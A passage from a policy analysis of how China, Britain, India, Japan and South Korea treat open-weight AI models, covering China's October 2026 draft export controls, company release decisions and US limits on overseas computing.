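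So far registration does not seem to have prevented open releases. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the same account assuring companies that they could continue selling abroad as usual. The account has an obvious interest in presenting the system as painless, and two early cases reveal little about how officials would treat a model that alarmed them.

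On 26 November, etnet reported on a plan by China's commerce ministry and other departments for the next five years of trade in services. The departments want Chinese companies to sell cloud computing and large models abroad, but they also want to keep technology from leaving the country. The plan suggests a preference for selling access over giving away weights, though it does not change the draft.

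Some companies have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, as Moonshot had done with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship without weights. It is hard to know how much the draft influenced these decisions. Alibaba had already kept a top model private earlier in 2026, apparently for business reasons, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro only a week after the announcement, too soon to have retrained it in response. But the government had been drafting the rules since the first half of the year and had consulted leading companies, so some of them probably knew what was coming.

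American policy may also reduce the supply of Chinese open models. The US rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November, and some overseas data centres already serving Chinese companies need permission to continue after 17 February 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all overseas computing could lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November, was already late. Fewer Chinese releases in 2027 would not necessarily mean Beijing had turned against open weights.

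### Makers and importers

The five governments have given very different amounts of explanation:

| Country | Main document | Treatment of open weights | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Lords committee report, 2024 (advice only) | Track and study them, but no ban | A ban would be disproportionate and probably ineffective, and competition matters |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 | No special restriction | A general preference for innovation and existing law |
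| Japan | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | No special rules | None |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force 2026 | Same duties as closed models above 10^26 operations | None specific to open weights |
| China | Draft export controls, October 2026 | Automatic licences for the largest and leading models | Support for open-source innovation, with controls for security |

Economic benefit is the most common reason. The Lords committee, the Indian and Chinese governments, American officials and European legislators all relied on some version of it. The benefit depends on what a country produces. For China, it includes foreign customers for its companies and influence over the technology other countries use. India and Britain mostly gain cheap models that their own businesses can adapt.

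The argument that a ban would not work is also stronger for some governments than for others. Webster wrote in July that Chinese companies supplied practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models. If Britain or Japan banned publication, its residents could still download Kimi K3, and so could anyone planning to attack them. China's government cannot make this argument so easily, since it could delay its own companies' releases.

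An importing country could instead ban the use of foreign weights, but that would mostly hurt its own companies. Some Indian businesses already use DeepSeek and Qwen, and Shivam writes that the Chinese draft could make future releases and commercial use less certain for them. Models they have already downloaded will keep working.

Countries that import AI models therefore have good reason to allow open weights but little control over whether they continue to get them. In June 2026, the United States cut off foreign access to two leading closed models, and four months later China proposed a licence for the largest open ones. South Korea has responded to this kind of dependence by paying for its own models. A country that cannot afford to do so can at least keep copies of the weights it relies on.
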